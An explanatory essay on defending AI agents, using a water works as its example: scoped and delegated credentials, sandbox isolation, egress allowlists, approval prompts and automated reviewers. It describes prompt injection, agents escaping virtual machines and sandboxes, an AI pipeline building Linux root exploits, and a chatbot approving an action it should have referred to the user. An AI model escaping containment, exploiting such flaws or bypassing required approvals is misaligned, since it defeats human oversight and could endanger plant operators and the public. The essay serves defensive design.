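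DPoP, the standard for this kind of proof, covers the type of request and the address it goes to, but not the request's body or the tool's arguments. An order for pump 3 and an order for a chlorine pump could go to the same address, so someone could swap one for the other without invalidating the proof. Silverlock's runtime therefore locks the complete request against changes before checking it, then sends exactly that request.

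An intermediary keeps the credential secret, but the model can still use the credential through it. If the credential included dosing rights and the intermediary's rules allowed dosing calls, an injected instruction could make the model change the dose without revealing the credential. The intermediary may also hold credentials for many agents, which makes it a valuable target.

### Passing on less authority

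Agents often give parts of a task to other agents. To investigate pump 3, the water-works agent might start a diagnosis sub-agent, which starts another to analyse vibration. If each agent passes its own token to the next, the vibration sub-agent can read every sensor in the plant. Surapani and colleagues hold that authority in a well-designed system should only narrow as agents delegate it.

In 2014, Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced macaroons, tokens that have this rule built in. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add restrictions to it but cannot remove those already on the copy they received. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a key and a piece of text. Nobody can feasibly compute the code without the key, and the code does not reveal the key.

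The control server keeps a secret key K and computes a first code, s₀ = HMAC(K, token number). Each new restriction produces a new code, with the previous code as the key:

| Holder | Restriction added | Code in the token |
|---|---|---|
| Water-works agent | r₁: read sensors, until 10:30 | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, r₁) |
| Diagnosis sub-agent | r₂: pump 3 only, until 10:15 | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, r₂) |
| Vibration sub-agent | r₃: vibration only, until 10:05 | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, r₃) |

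The server adds r₁ when it issues the token, the water-works agent adds r₂ at the first delegation, and the diagnosis sub-agent adds r₃ at the second. The vibration sub-agent receives the token number, all three restrictions and the code s₃, but not the earlier codes.

At 10:03 the sub-agent requests pump 3's vibration readings. The control server starts from K, recomputes the codes and confirms that the result matches s₃. It then checks that the request meets all three restrictions and returns the readings. A request for the pump's power consumption would fail r₃. If the sub-agent deleted r₃ from the list, the server would compute s₂, which does not match s₃. Adding a line that permits dosing would not help either, because every restriction must hold and r₁ allows only reading.

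Neither delegation requires contacting the authorisation server, which suits agents that start many short-lived helpers, but the server has no record of who delegated to whom unless the restrictions include it. OAuth has another method, token exchange, in which a program gives the authorisation server one token and receives another. As Silverlock explains, the new token can be narrower and can list the earlier actors in the chain, but how narrow it is depends on the server's policy. The works would get a better record of the chain but would have to rely on that policy to narrow each new token.

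Narrowing a sub-agent's token protects the plant only if the sub-agent cannot get the parent's wider token some other way. If both agents run under the same account and the parent keeps its token in a shared folder, the sub-agent can use the parent's token. A sub-agent that receives narrow tokens from two parents may also be able to do something that neither parent could.

### Where the chain breaks

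A service may offer scopes that are too coarse for the task. Suppose the agent needs to restart a ventilation fan, and the control server has only two scopes, one for reading and one for operating equipment. The operating scope also covers the dosing pumps, so the works has to grant dosing access or give up the automatic restart. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, describes a gap between the fine-grained control people expect and what identity systems provide in its March response to NIST. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request permission as specific as restarting one named fan, but the control server would have to enforce that restriction.

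Old keys can bypass these controls. A developer may test an agent with a long-lived API key, a fixed secret that often opens a whole service to anyone who has it. NIST finds such keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, and warns that an agent trying to finish its task may find a forgotten one and use it. An earlier draft of the Model Context Protocol gave this practice some support by making authorisation optional and directing local servers to take their credentials from the environment, the settings that a computer passes to its programs. If an engineer has left a dosing key in those settings, the agent could use it to act beyond the limits of its own token.

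Sub-agents can outlast the authority that created them. With the macaroon above, every token in the chain stops working by 10:30, even if a sub-agent writes a later expiry time into it. But if the planner cancels the task at 10:02, the vibration sub-agent can keep reading until 10:05 unless the control server is notified. Token exchange can leave a longer gap. An authorisation server that sets every new token to last an hour might issue one at 10:15 that lasts until 11:15, 45 minutes after the original grant ends. Under Silverlock's rule, a task's credential must expire no later than the task, and renewing it must never extend the task's maximum lifetime.

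The service that receives a token may not check it properly. A control server that verifies only the signature would accept a token issued for the maintenance server. In another of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's scenarios, a company grants an outside scheduling component broad access at start-up. When an attacker takes over the component, the support agent that uses it still relies on the old permission decisions, so the attacker reaches account functions that should have needed a new check on each request. Microsoft says every service should check the token's claims, roles and scope on each call, even when another part of the organisation's system has already checked them.

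### What a short lifetime achieves

Short-lived tokens are a common solution to these problems, and they greatly reduce the harm from a credential that later turns up in a log. A ten-minute token stolen at a random moment in its life has five minutes left on average, compared with six months for a one-year key. Agents that run for minutes have little need for a key that lasts a year.

A token is fully usable until it expires. An agent that makes one call a second can make 300 calls before a five-minute token expires, and a dangerous dosing change needs only one. Expiry also doesn't stop an agent from misusing its own token, because the token has to be valid whenever the agent is working. If the runtime renews the token automatically, the agent can keep its access beyond the lifetime stated in the token.

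DPoP helps against theft, because a stolen token is useless without the key. An organisation can guard against misuse by the agent itself by removing permissions partway through a task. In Silverlock's finance example, the agent is at first allowed to contact the processor's support desk. Once the agent has fetched the processor's report, the runtime passes the report to the model only after every enforcement point confirms that it has closed the route to the support desk. If a hidden instruction in a ledger then tells the agent to send the account history to support, the attempt fails, even though the ten minutes are not over. The example illustrates a design and does not test it. The design depends on someone deciding in advance which events should remove which permissions.

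For protecting the dosing, a token's scope matters much more than its lifetime. A ten-minute token with dosing rights is dangerous until it expires, whereas a year-long token without them cannot change the dose at all, provided the control server enforces the scope. Short lifetimes are most useful for permissions the agent needs, such as creating orders.

### Standards work at NIST

NIST is trying to turn these practices into shared guidance through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project in February 2026 in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked how an organisation should issue and revoke an agent's keys, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict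 what the agent will need. They were considering standards including OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. They limited the first phase to agents inside organisations, excluding those from untrusted outside sources.

The paper drew more than 600 responses before comments closed in April. *Back to the Future*, published in August, drew on them. NIST (2026) published its final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse in September, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026) followed in October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the ten tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity that an organisation can trace to whoever launched it, and whose access is minimal, temporary and revocable. They also separate what an agent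 may do from what it decides to try, and call for a record of its actions that the agent cannot alter. The tenets cover consumer agents as well, which the February paper had left for later.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. The listing for Galluzzo's (2026) talk on 10 November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, still describes the demonstration project as planned. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments" ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI). The centre has published a summary of the comments there and now takes feedback continuously, but it has not yet published the practice guide, with working examples and build details. Organisations can improve their credentials in the meantime, since NIST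 says they can already use existing standards to issue tightly scoped tokens for a single audience.

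## Isolating the agent's computer and network

Permission rules and credentials control the requests an agent makes through its tools, but many agents can also write and run programs. To find out why pump 3 draws too much power, the water-works agent might write a script that compares a year of vibration readings. The script does not go through the permission checker, so it can attempt anything the agent's computer permits, including contacting the dosing controller directly. A sandbox limits which files such a script can open and which machines it can contact.

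These limits hold even when hostile text has misled the model, which still happens with recent models. Anthropic reports that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model in one prompt-injection benchmark succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

### What the sandbox shares with its host

A sandbox shares some parts of its host computer. A fault in a shared part can let the agent's code escape, so sandboxes that share less are generally more secure, but they are also slower or harder to run. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system. It controls memory, files and devices, and every program has to use system calls to request access to them.

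The lightest kind of sandbox restricts an ordinary process (a running program) by having the kernel block some of its requests. Emilua's *Software sandboxing* (2025) follows a 2009 conference talk in defining sandboxing as a program giving up privileges through its own code, without needing an administrator. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, restricts its commands in this way. By default, according to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, these commands can change most files in the project folder and read most other files that the user can read, but they cannot contact anything on the network. OpenAI allows broad read access because compilers and similar tools need files from across the machine, though some of the readable files may contain API keys.

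Such a sandbox shares the kernel and much of the file system with the host, so the restrictions have to cover everything that matters and the kernel has to enforce them correctly. People and programs outside the sandbox also have to handle carefully any files the agent has changed. OpenAI points out that the agent could alter an installed package that the user's editor later runs outside the sandbox. At the water works, an engineer might run the agent's vibration script on a workstation connected to the dosing controller.

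A container gives a group of processes its own view of the computer, usually with separate files and a separate process list. Dixon's *Linux containers in 500 lines of code* builds one from several Linux kernel features. Namespaces limit what the processes can see, capabilities limit what an administrator inside the container can do, and control groups limit memory, disk traffic and processor time. A container can hide most of the host's files, but it still relies on the host's kernel. Its isolation therefore requires a sound kernel and a setup that combines these features properly, which Dixon found tricky because they overlap. One of them, the user namespace, has exposed many flaws that let a program gain privileges. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, says the strength of container isolation depends on the setup.

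A user-space kernel, such as gVisor, is an ordinary program that stands in for the host's kernel. It intercepts the system calls the agent's code makes, and itself needs only a smaller range of calls to the host's kernel. To escape, the code would normally have to defeat the user-space kernel and then find a flaw in the part of the host's kernel that the user-space kernel still uses. Anthropic's documentation rates this isolation as excellent if it is set up correctly, with medium to high performance overhead.

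A small virtual machine, such as one that Firecracker creates, has its own complete kernel. If the agent's code takes over that kernel, it still controls nothing outside the virtual machine. The host and the virtual machine share the processor and the software that creates the virtual machine and supplies its devices, and this shared hardware and software sometimes fails to keep the two apart. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that when OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research systems in autumn 2026, the agents found ways out of virtual machines and a way to exchange messages through the processor's cache.

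The strongest separation is to run the agent on a dedicated computer. This computer shares no processor, memory or kernel with anything valuable, so if the agent's code exploits a flaw in one of these, it gains access only to a machine that holds nothing else. The agent's computer and the valuable systems may still share the network, administrators' accounts and storage, so these have to be secure. A dedicated computer is affordable for a factory with one agent, but hardly for a company that starts thousands of agents for a few minutes each.

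In *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, the security researchers Cohen and Fogel (2026) examined 14 sandbox products, including containers, user-space kernels and small virtual machines, and found that every category could fail. They also note that isolation protects the host from the sandbox but doesn't stop code in the sandbox from using what is already there. For example, a dosing credential left in the sandbox is just as usable in a virtual machine as in a container.

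### OpenAI's search for kernel flaws

Restricted processes and containers are only as reliable as the kernel beneath them. In October 2026, OpenAI ran a pipeline of AI agents on the latest Linux kernel to find flaws, confirm them and write patches. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, reports 948 local privilege escalation flaws, each of which lets someone with an ordinary account become root, the administrator who controls the whole machine.

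Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how the agents built the exploits. One group of agents picked out the security-relevant kernel code that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of more than 40 million lines. A second group searched that code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents tried to trigger each one in isolated virtual machines and reproduced 1,724 of them. A further group used the most promising flaws to attack machines running a standard desktop version of Linux with its normal protections on. These agents produced 1,169 working attacks that gained root. OpenAI grouped the attacks by cause and counted 948 separate flaws. The run cost $1,213,430, or $1,279 per flaw.

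These are the company's own figures. In an early run, reviewers found that 20 of the 200 successes the agents claimed had used a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI then added an independent check. The kernel's maintainers provide some outside support for the result. When the work ended after 10 days, 61 of the flaws had patches in the main kernel and 43 more had patches in staging, but most of the 948 did not yet have a published fix.

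The cost of finding such flaws fell by more than half in three months, even though maintainers were strengthening the kernel. A similar run in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had found 166 flaws at about $3,094 each, according to iTnews' *Low-privileged accounts on unpatched systems as good as root* (2026). Hacking contests have paid $20,000 to $70,000 for a single attack of this kind.

An organisation should now assume that a determined attacker can escape a sandbox that shares the host's kernel. OpenAI similarly warns that, on a system without the latest patches, an ordinary account is equivalent to root for a well-resourced attacker. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's own evaluations had already taken control of a host through a known flaw in the kernel that the host shared with their container.

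The 948 attacks may not all work from inside a container, because the agents started from an ordinary account on a desktop system, and a sandbox that blocks a system call also blocks the flaws that depend on it. An agent would need only one usable flaw to escape, however. OpenAI also tried the pipeline on a hardened kernel that exposes less to attack, adapted from one that Google uses for a security contest. The pipeline produced 21 root attacks for $32,936, or about $1,570 each. The hardening raised the cost per attack by less than a quarter, though this much smaller run may have found the easiest flaws first.

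OpenAI recommends further layers of isolation, such as gVisor and Firecracker. It stresses installing updates promptly, because it expects that less capable models may also be able to exploit a flaw once it is disclosed. Another inexpensive option for the water works is to keep everything else off the agent's host. An escape through a kernel flaw then gains little beyond the machine's network connection, whereas it would expose the maintenance database if that ran on the same machine. The works should enforce its network limits on a different machine, since code that controls the host's kernel can switch off any filter that runs there.

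### Limiting where the agent can connect

A script with an unrestricted connection could send plant data anywhere and try every machine on the plant's network. An egress allowlist names the destinations that the sandbox may contact. For the water-works agent, it might read:

```
control server        sensor readings
maintenance server    maintenance orders
pump manufacturer     manuals
everything else       refuse
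```

A proxy, a program that passes requests between the sandbox and the network, usually enforces the list. The agent's code sends a request to the proxy, which checks the destination against the list and either forwards the request or refuses it. The reply returns through the proxy.

This protects the plant only if the code has no other way out. Some sandboxes just put the proxy's address in a setting that programs are supposed to read. A program that ignores the setting can connect directly, so the list prevents accidents at most. The works can make the proxy unavoidable with a firewall that drops all other traffic from the sandbox, as complete mediation requires. The restrictions must also cover supporting services, such as the one that translates site names into network addresses.

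A proxy that reads only the destination of each request has to treat every request to the control server alike. One that decrypts the traffic can let the agent fetch sensor readings and refuse any request to change a setting. However, it then handles everything the agent sends in readable form, and a fault in the proxy can open a way out of the sandbox. According to *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, the barrier that failed in an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 was the only permitted proxy.

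Even a faultless proxy gives the agent some of the network access of every machine on the allowlist. The control server is connected to the dosing controller, so an agent that can contact the server could try to affect the dosing through it. An allowlist that names only machines can't prevent this, so the server's credential check has to. If the maintenance server fetches documents from any web address in an order, the agent could use it to contact sites that the allowlist excludes. Likewise, a server that downloads software packages on request gives the sandbox an indirect connection to the packages' sources. In each case the server is a confused deputy, because it uses its own network access on the agent's behalf.

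Information can also leave through a permitted website. Anything the agent enters in a search box or support form on the manufacturer's site goes to the manufacturer. Hostile text can come in through the same connection. Anthropic gives the example of a connector to GitHub, a site where developers share code. Even after an organisation has audited the connector, it can load a document with planted instructions into the model's context.

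Before adding a destination, the works should ask what anyone with the agent's credentials could do through it. A local server with a fixed set of manuals adds almost no reach, but a public file-sharing service adds a great deal. One outside destination may be unavoidable, because if the agent's runtime is inside the sandbox and another company hosts the model, the sandbox has to contact that company at every step.

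### Rating a sandbox

The word "sandboxed" can describe anything from a setting that programs may ignore to a separate virtual machine. To make such products comparable, georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, proposed a scale in March 2026. It rates seven layers of a sandbox separately, each for the strength of its protection and for how finely an operator can adjust it. Strength runs from 0 to 4:

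| Strength | Meaning | Example for the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No protection | Unrestricted connection |
| 1 | The agent's code can ignore it | Proxy address in a setting |
| 2 | A separate program enforces it, and an operator can change it | Proxy that all traffic must pass through |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it, and nobody can undo it during the session | Filter in the kernel |
| 4 | The thing to attack is absent | No network device |

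A copy of the detailed rules by aliathiullah, in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, lists scores for common mechanisms that can be used to rate the water-works agent. In this example, the agent's code runs in an ordinary container that can access only one working folder. The host limits its memory and processor time, and a proxy on another machine enforces the allowlist. An intermediary outside the sandbox holds the credentials. The second column of scores shows what would change if the works moved the agent to a small virtual machine with its own disk.

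| Layer | Protection | Container | Small virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | Container or virtual machine | 2 | 4 |
| Resource limits | Caps on memory and processor time | 3 | 4 |
| Files | One working folder or a separate disk | 2 | 4 |
| Network | Proxy with an allowlist | 2 | 2 |
| Credentials | Intermediary outside the sandbox | 4 | 4 |
| Actions | Permission checker | 2 | 2 |
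| Records | Log of every tool call | 2 | 2 |

The working folder would score 3 by itself, but it depends on the container, so its score cannot be higher than the container's. The credentials can score higher than the container because they stay outside it.

Moving to a virtual machine raises three scores but does little to protect the dosing, because the agent can still contact the control server through the proxy. The server's refusal protects the dosing, but the scale covers only what the sandbox itself enforces, so it counts neither that refusal nor the duty operator's approval. The scale's author warns that a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials gives a false sense of security, and considers this arrangement the most common. E2B, a product built on Firecracker, scores 4 for separation from the host but 1 for credentials, because its agents can read them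 freely.

The scores are less useful for ranking kinds of isolation. A restricted process can score 3 while an ordinary container scores 2, because the scale gives higher scores to restrictions that nobody can undo, regardless of how much of the kernel the sandbox exposes. gVisor also scores 3, although a restricted process can expose more of the kernel. Given OpenAI's result, a 3 seems too high for any sandbox that gives its code wide access to the host's kernel.

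The scale also has rules for deciding from the scores whether a particular threat is addressed. Data theft counts as addressed if the files, network and credentials layers all score at least 2. The water-works container meets that standard, and would still meet it if someone added a public file-sharing site to the allowlist.

Coder's chief executive likes the scale but says it has no layer for what happens after a sandbox fails, such as an automatic shutdown or the replacement of credentials, and that its score for records doesn't account for how quickly a warning reaches a person. He also notes that nearly all of the 26 product ratings come from documentation instead of hands-on tests. The project does include a program that checks a sandbox from inside, and its findings could be compared with the ratings.

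### Removing the connection

A sandbox with no network device gets the highest network score, but the agent inside it cannot look anything up online. OpenAI has accepted a version of this trade-off for training. On 23 October 2026, it announced that its frontier models, the most advanced it builds, would have no live internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The models instead use an "offline world" of saved web pages, where they can still learn to browse, search and use applications. Agents may exchange messages only with approved agents.

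OpenAI decided to train its advanced models without internet access after months of incidents in which models broke into outside systems. The company wants to be able to prevent unauthorised internet access at any time, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). It considers offline training the responsible choice given the present state of alignment research, monitoring and internet infrastructure, and says that training and most testing do not need the live internet.

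A configuration error let a model out of OpenAI's offline environment on 20 September, and OpenAI paused frontier training until 1 October while it strengthened the containment. The agents it assigned to look for weaknesses found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. That is encouraging, but they may have found routes that were difficult to use or easy to detect. Even with no live access in the models' environment, OpenAI still depends on the virtual machines and network settings around it.

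Some people who have worked on these systems doubted that disconnection was practical. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He also questioned whether the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. In September, an OpenAI security engineer who posts anonymously replied to readers who kept telling him to just disconnect the models. He wrote that training needs many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and modify the training environments.

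OpenAI's policy avoids part of Adler's objection because it removes internet access from the models' environment without requiring researchers to move into the data centre. The engineer's objection still applies, because when thousands of people change the environments, any of them may add a tool or setting that reconnects an environment to the outside.

Anthropic had begun to restrict live access for its newest models about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, but it objects that complex web tasks are hard to simulate offline. A model can practise finding a fact on a saved page, but to practise changing a hotel booking it needs a site that responds to each choice, rejects invalid dates and keeps a record of earlier steps. Someone has to build that simulation, and a model trained on a poor one may learn habits that fail on real sites. OpenAI's approach therefore seems better suited to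 reading and coding than to long interactions with live services. It also applies only to training, and many of the resulting models will power agents that browse the live web for customers.

The water-works agent needs a live connection much less than a general web agent does, because it uses the same few sources every day. The works could copy the pump manuals into the sandbox and have a separate program deliver sensor readings as files, perhaps over a one-way link like those used in industrial plants. Another program could collect the agent's maintenance orders. If the runtime and the model are outside the sandbox, the agent's code then needs no network device. A hostile instruction in a copied manual could still mislead the model, but any script the model wrote would have no connection to the dosing controller. The agent would lose access to any document that had not been copied.

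The program that collects the orders would become the main way out of the sandbox, and it can be very simple. It could accept only an equipment number from the maintenance register, a job from a fixed list and a short note for the fitter. An engineer could read and test all of that code, which nobody can do with the Linux kernel. A person would still have to read the note, as with any free text in an order.

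## Approvals, interlocks and physical limits at the resource

A maintenance order can pass every check so far, with a real pump, a job from the fixed list and a valid credential, even if it would take the last working chlorine pump out of service. A person can still refuse the order before it takes effect, or the plant's own equipment can block the harmful action.

### Approving one exact operation

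Suppose the agent proposes an order to replace the seal on chlorine pump 2, which staff must stop for the job. The permission rules send such orders to the duty operator, who reads and approves this one. If the runtime records only that she approved `create_order`, the agent could change the pump number afterwards or reuse the approval next week.

Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, draw on their work with agents at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray laboratory in Illinois. They recommend associating each approval with a specific target, a proposed change and the conditions under which it is valid, then checking it again before execution. For the seal, the record might read:

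```
operation     create_order
target        chlorine pump 2
job           replace seal, pump stopped for 2 hours
approved by   duty operator
valid only    while chlorine pump 1 is running
expires       14:30
uses          1
```

One way to enforce this is with a digest, a short code computed from the complete request that changes if any part of the request changes. The operator's approval covers the digest. When the order arrives, the maintenance server computes the digest again and refuses the order if the two differ. It also checks whether the approval has expired or already been used, and whether pump 1 is running. If pump 1 fails at 13:50, carrying out an order that was reasonable to approve at 13:40 would stop chlorination. The expiry time protects against changes that the other checks don't cover.

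Du and colleagues add that remembering a past approval must not authorise a later action. The maintenance server must therefore not rely on a record in the agent's memory that the operator approves seal replacements. Some products do let an approval last. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) mentions two coding agents, Copilot CLI and Codex, that distinguish a one-off approval from permission for a session or longer. The longer kind is in effect a new permission rule and should be reviewed as one.

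The operator also has to see what she is approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some products ask "Allow this action?" without context, while others show the raw command, which technical users can judge but most other people can't. Even a technical user may learn little from the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a setup script, where approval authorises whatever code the script contains. A better prompt for the seal would state that pump 2 will stop for two hours and pump 1 will have no standby. A program outside the model should write that text from the request itself, since a misled model could describe a dangerous order as routine.

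Approving operations one at a time doesn't limit their total. In tests for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a payment split into small pieces always went through when the rules set no limit on the combined amount, because each piece was too small to need approval. With a limit on the total over a period, the same attack never succeeded.

### Approving without reading

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands they approved were probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests they read plans more closely than commands. These are the largest recent measurements of how people handle such prompts, though Anthropic sells an alternative to the prompts.

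Anthropic also ran an experiment through a research vendor with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer guarding a real database. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. I expect the true figure for experienced staff to be higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be much higher before anyone could rely on it.

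*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports a similar drift among people who review agent-written code. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points for Copilot's code and 3.8 points for Devin's, and barely moved for two agents with few repeat reviewers. Reviewers who handled several agents' code tended to become more lenient towards most of them. This suggests that the reviewers changed, although the agents may all have been improving too.

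*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver as well as habit. Many users stop the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 105 of 290 reports partly to failures of user review, and in 80 the user had allowed actions without prompting. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, which makes this look less reckless. Watching and interrupting is a reasonable way to supervise code edits that can be undone, but the interruption may come too late when the agent is operating a chlorine pump.

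Safety engineers have long been cautious about relying on people. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one in a hundred. These figures are for operators responding to a plant's alarms, which is easier than spotting one bad request among hundreds of routine ones. The works should not assume a failure rate as low as one in ten for the seal approval unless the approval prompts are rare and clear.

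Approval prompts should be rare, but the ones to keep must be chosen carefully. *Approve What, Exactly?* simulated sessions in which each prompt made the next approval more likely. A policy that asked only about amounts and new payees still had an attack success rate of 31%, and 25 percentage points of that came from actions the policy no longer asked about. The strength of the fatigue effect was an assumption, so the exact numbers matter little, but they show how cutting prompts can remove ones that are needed. At the works, the operator should be asked to approve every order that stops a chlorine pump, but not an order for a new light bulb.

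### A second approver

A few operations need approval from two people, because one mistaken or dishonest employee could otherwise remove protection that everyone else relies on. At the works, these might include widening the dosing limits, disabling an interlock for maintenance or giving the agent a new writable channel. Requiring two approvals for routine jobs such as seal replacements would mostly produce more prompts.

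If two approvers each miss a bad request with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, both miss it with probability *p*². At HSE's typical figure of one in ten, that is one in a hundred. At the 86.4% miss rate in Anthropic's experiment, a second inattentive approver adds very little, because both would still miss about 75% of bad requests.

The mistakes are seldom independent either, because the second approver may see the first signature and assume that a colleague has checked the request. The works can reduce this by showing each approver the full request but not the other's decision. Both must approve the same digest, and neither can be the person who made the request. The rule also fails if an agent can use a staff member's login, since it could then supply one of the two signatures. A works with one operator at night would have to leave these operations until morning, which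 is a good reason to restrict the rule to changes that can wait.

### Automated reviewers

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue by having another model review the agent's actions. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design. File searches and other safe tools run without review, as do edits inside the project folder. For other actions, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might sway it towards a bad decision, or the tools' results, which might contain injected instructions. The reviewer first makes a quick pass to flag suspicious actions, then reasons about the flagged ones in a slower second pass. If it refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

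Anthropic has published several miss rates for this reviewer, from different versions and tests:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, before and after improvements | 12%, then 7% |
| The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |

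In the original evaluation, the reviewer also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. When it missed a dangerous action, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

The reviewer did far better than the testers on the same commands, and requiring both to approve would have helped little. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer allowed, so the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

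Other results are harder to attribute to the reviewer. With auto mode on, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts against three recent Claude models succeeded, but on average only 0.09% succeeded even with permission prompts off and no additional safeguards. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

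A stress test from outside the company had a much less favourable result. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios about operating software systems. Many of those actions were file edits that never reached the reviewer. The report is second-hand and the test was built around hard cases, so 81% is a poor estimate for ordinary work. The test does show that the miss rate depends heavily on which actions the reviewer sees and how clearly the user has stated what is allowed.

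For routine coding, I find the case for automated review fairly convincing, because the realistic alternative is a tired person or no review at all. The case is much weaker for a waterworks, because the reviewer is itself a language model and can't be guaranteed to catch every dangerous action. Even a 7% miss rate is too high for an action that could poison people. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice is sensible if the high-stakes prompts are few and the automated reviewer handles the rest, even though Anthropic found that people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

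### What users can control

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 research proposals and open-source systems that let users influence an agent's permissions. Twelve tried to reduce the user's effort, eleven expressed the rules formally, and twelve enforced them deterministically, meaning that the same request under the same rules always has the same outcome. None did all three. Michael and Roesner think such a system is achievable, since several proposals already combine two of the aims. I suspect that combining all three is harder than it looks, because reducing effort usually means having a model guess or translate what the user wants. If the model gets this wrong, the system will consistently enforce the wrong rule.

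They also examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Most relied on frequent approval prompts. Where there was an alternative, it was usually to have a model approve actions. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and users could not approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permissions for the user to set.

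In the Claude chatbot, the "Needs approval" setting failed as a barrier. With it selected, the chatbot approved the creation of an email draft without asking the user. Michael and Roesner noticed this, reproduced it at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unsent draft does little harm, but users thought a person had to approve the action when a model could do so, and they could prevent this only by blocking the tool. At the works, the same misunderstanding would leave the duty operator believing that she sees every order that stops a pump.

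Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it. Claude Cowork did not carry folder permissions into new sessions, but an old session kept them when reopened.

### Gateways and one-way links

Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and run physical plants. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. According to the guidance, language models will probably be used mostly in business networks, perhaps on data exported from the plant. The guidance also advises limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems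 can escalate before operators notice them.

The water-works agent only needs to read from the plant, and a read-only gateway can enforce that limit. The gateway is a program between the agent's computer and the control system that passes on requests for readings and refuses requests to change anything. Du and colleagues recommend one for scientific instruments that exposes a named list of channels, read-only by default, and allows writing only on the channels a particular task requires. At the water works, no channel would be writable. No change to the agent's code can lift the restriction, and the gateway can also record the agent's traffic and limit how fast commands arrive.

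A gateway controls only the traffic that goes through it. Du and colleagues describe a related limit in BAIT MCP, a server that connects agents to instruments at their laboratory. An agent can always read a device, but the control system rejects its writes while an experiment is running, because the write and the experiment need the same slot. The control system cannot reject a command sent to a motor by another route. Du and colleagues therefore want every program that can change an instrument to share one lock, as close to the hardware as possible, which an operator can override. BAIT MCP also has no approval step, by design. The agent's runtime has to provide one, or the agent would be able to move hardware without review.

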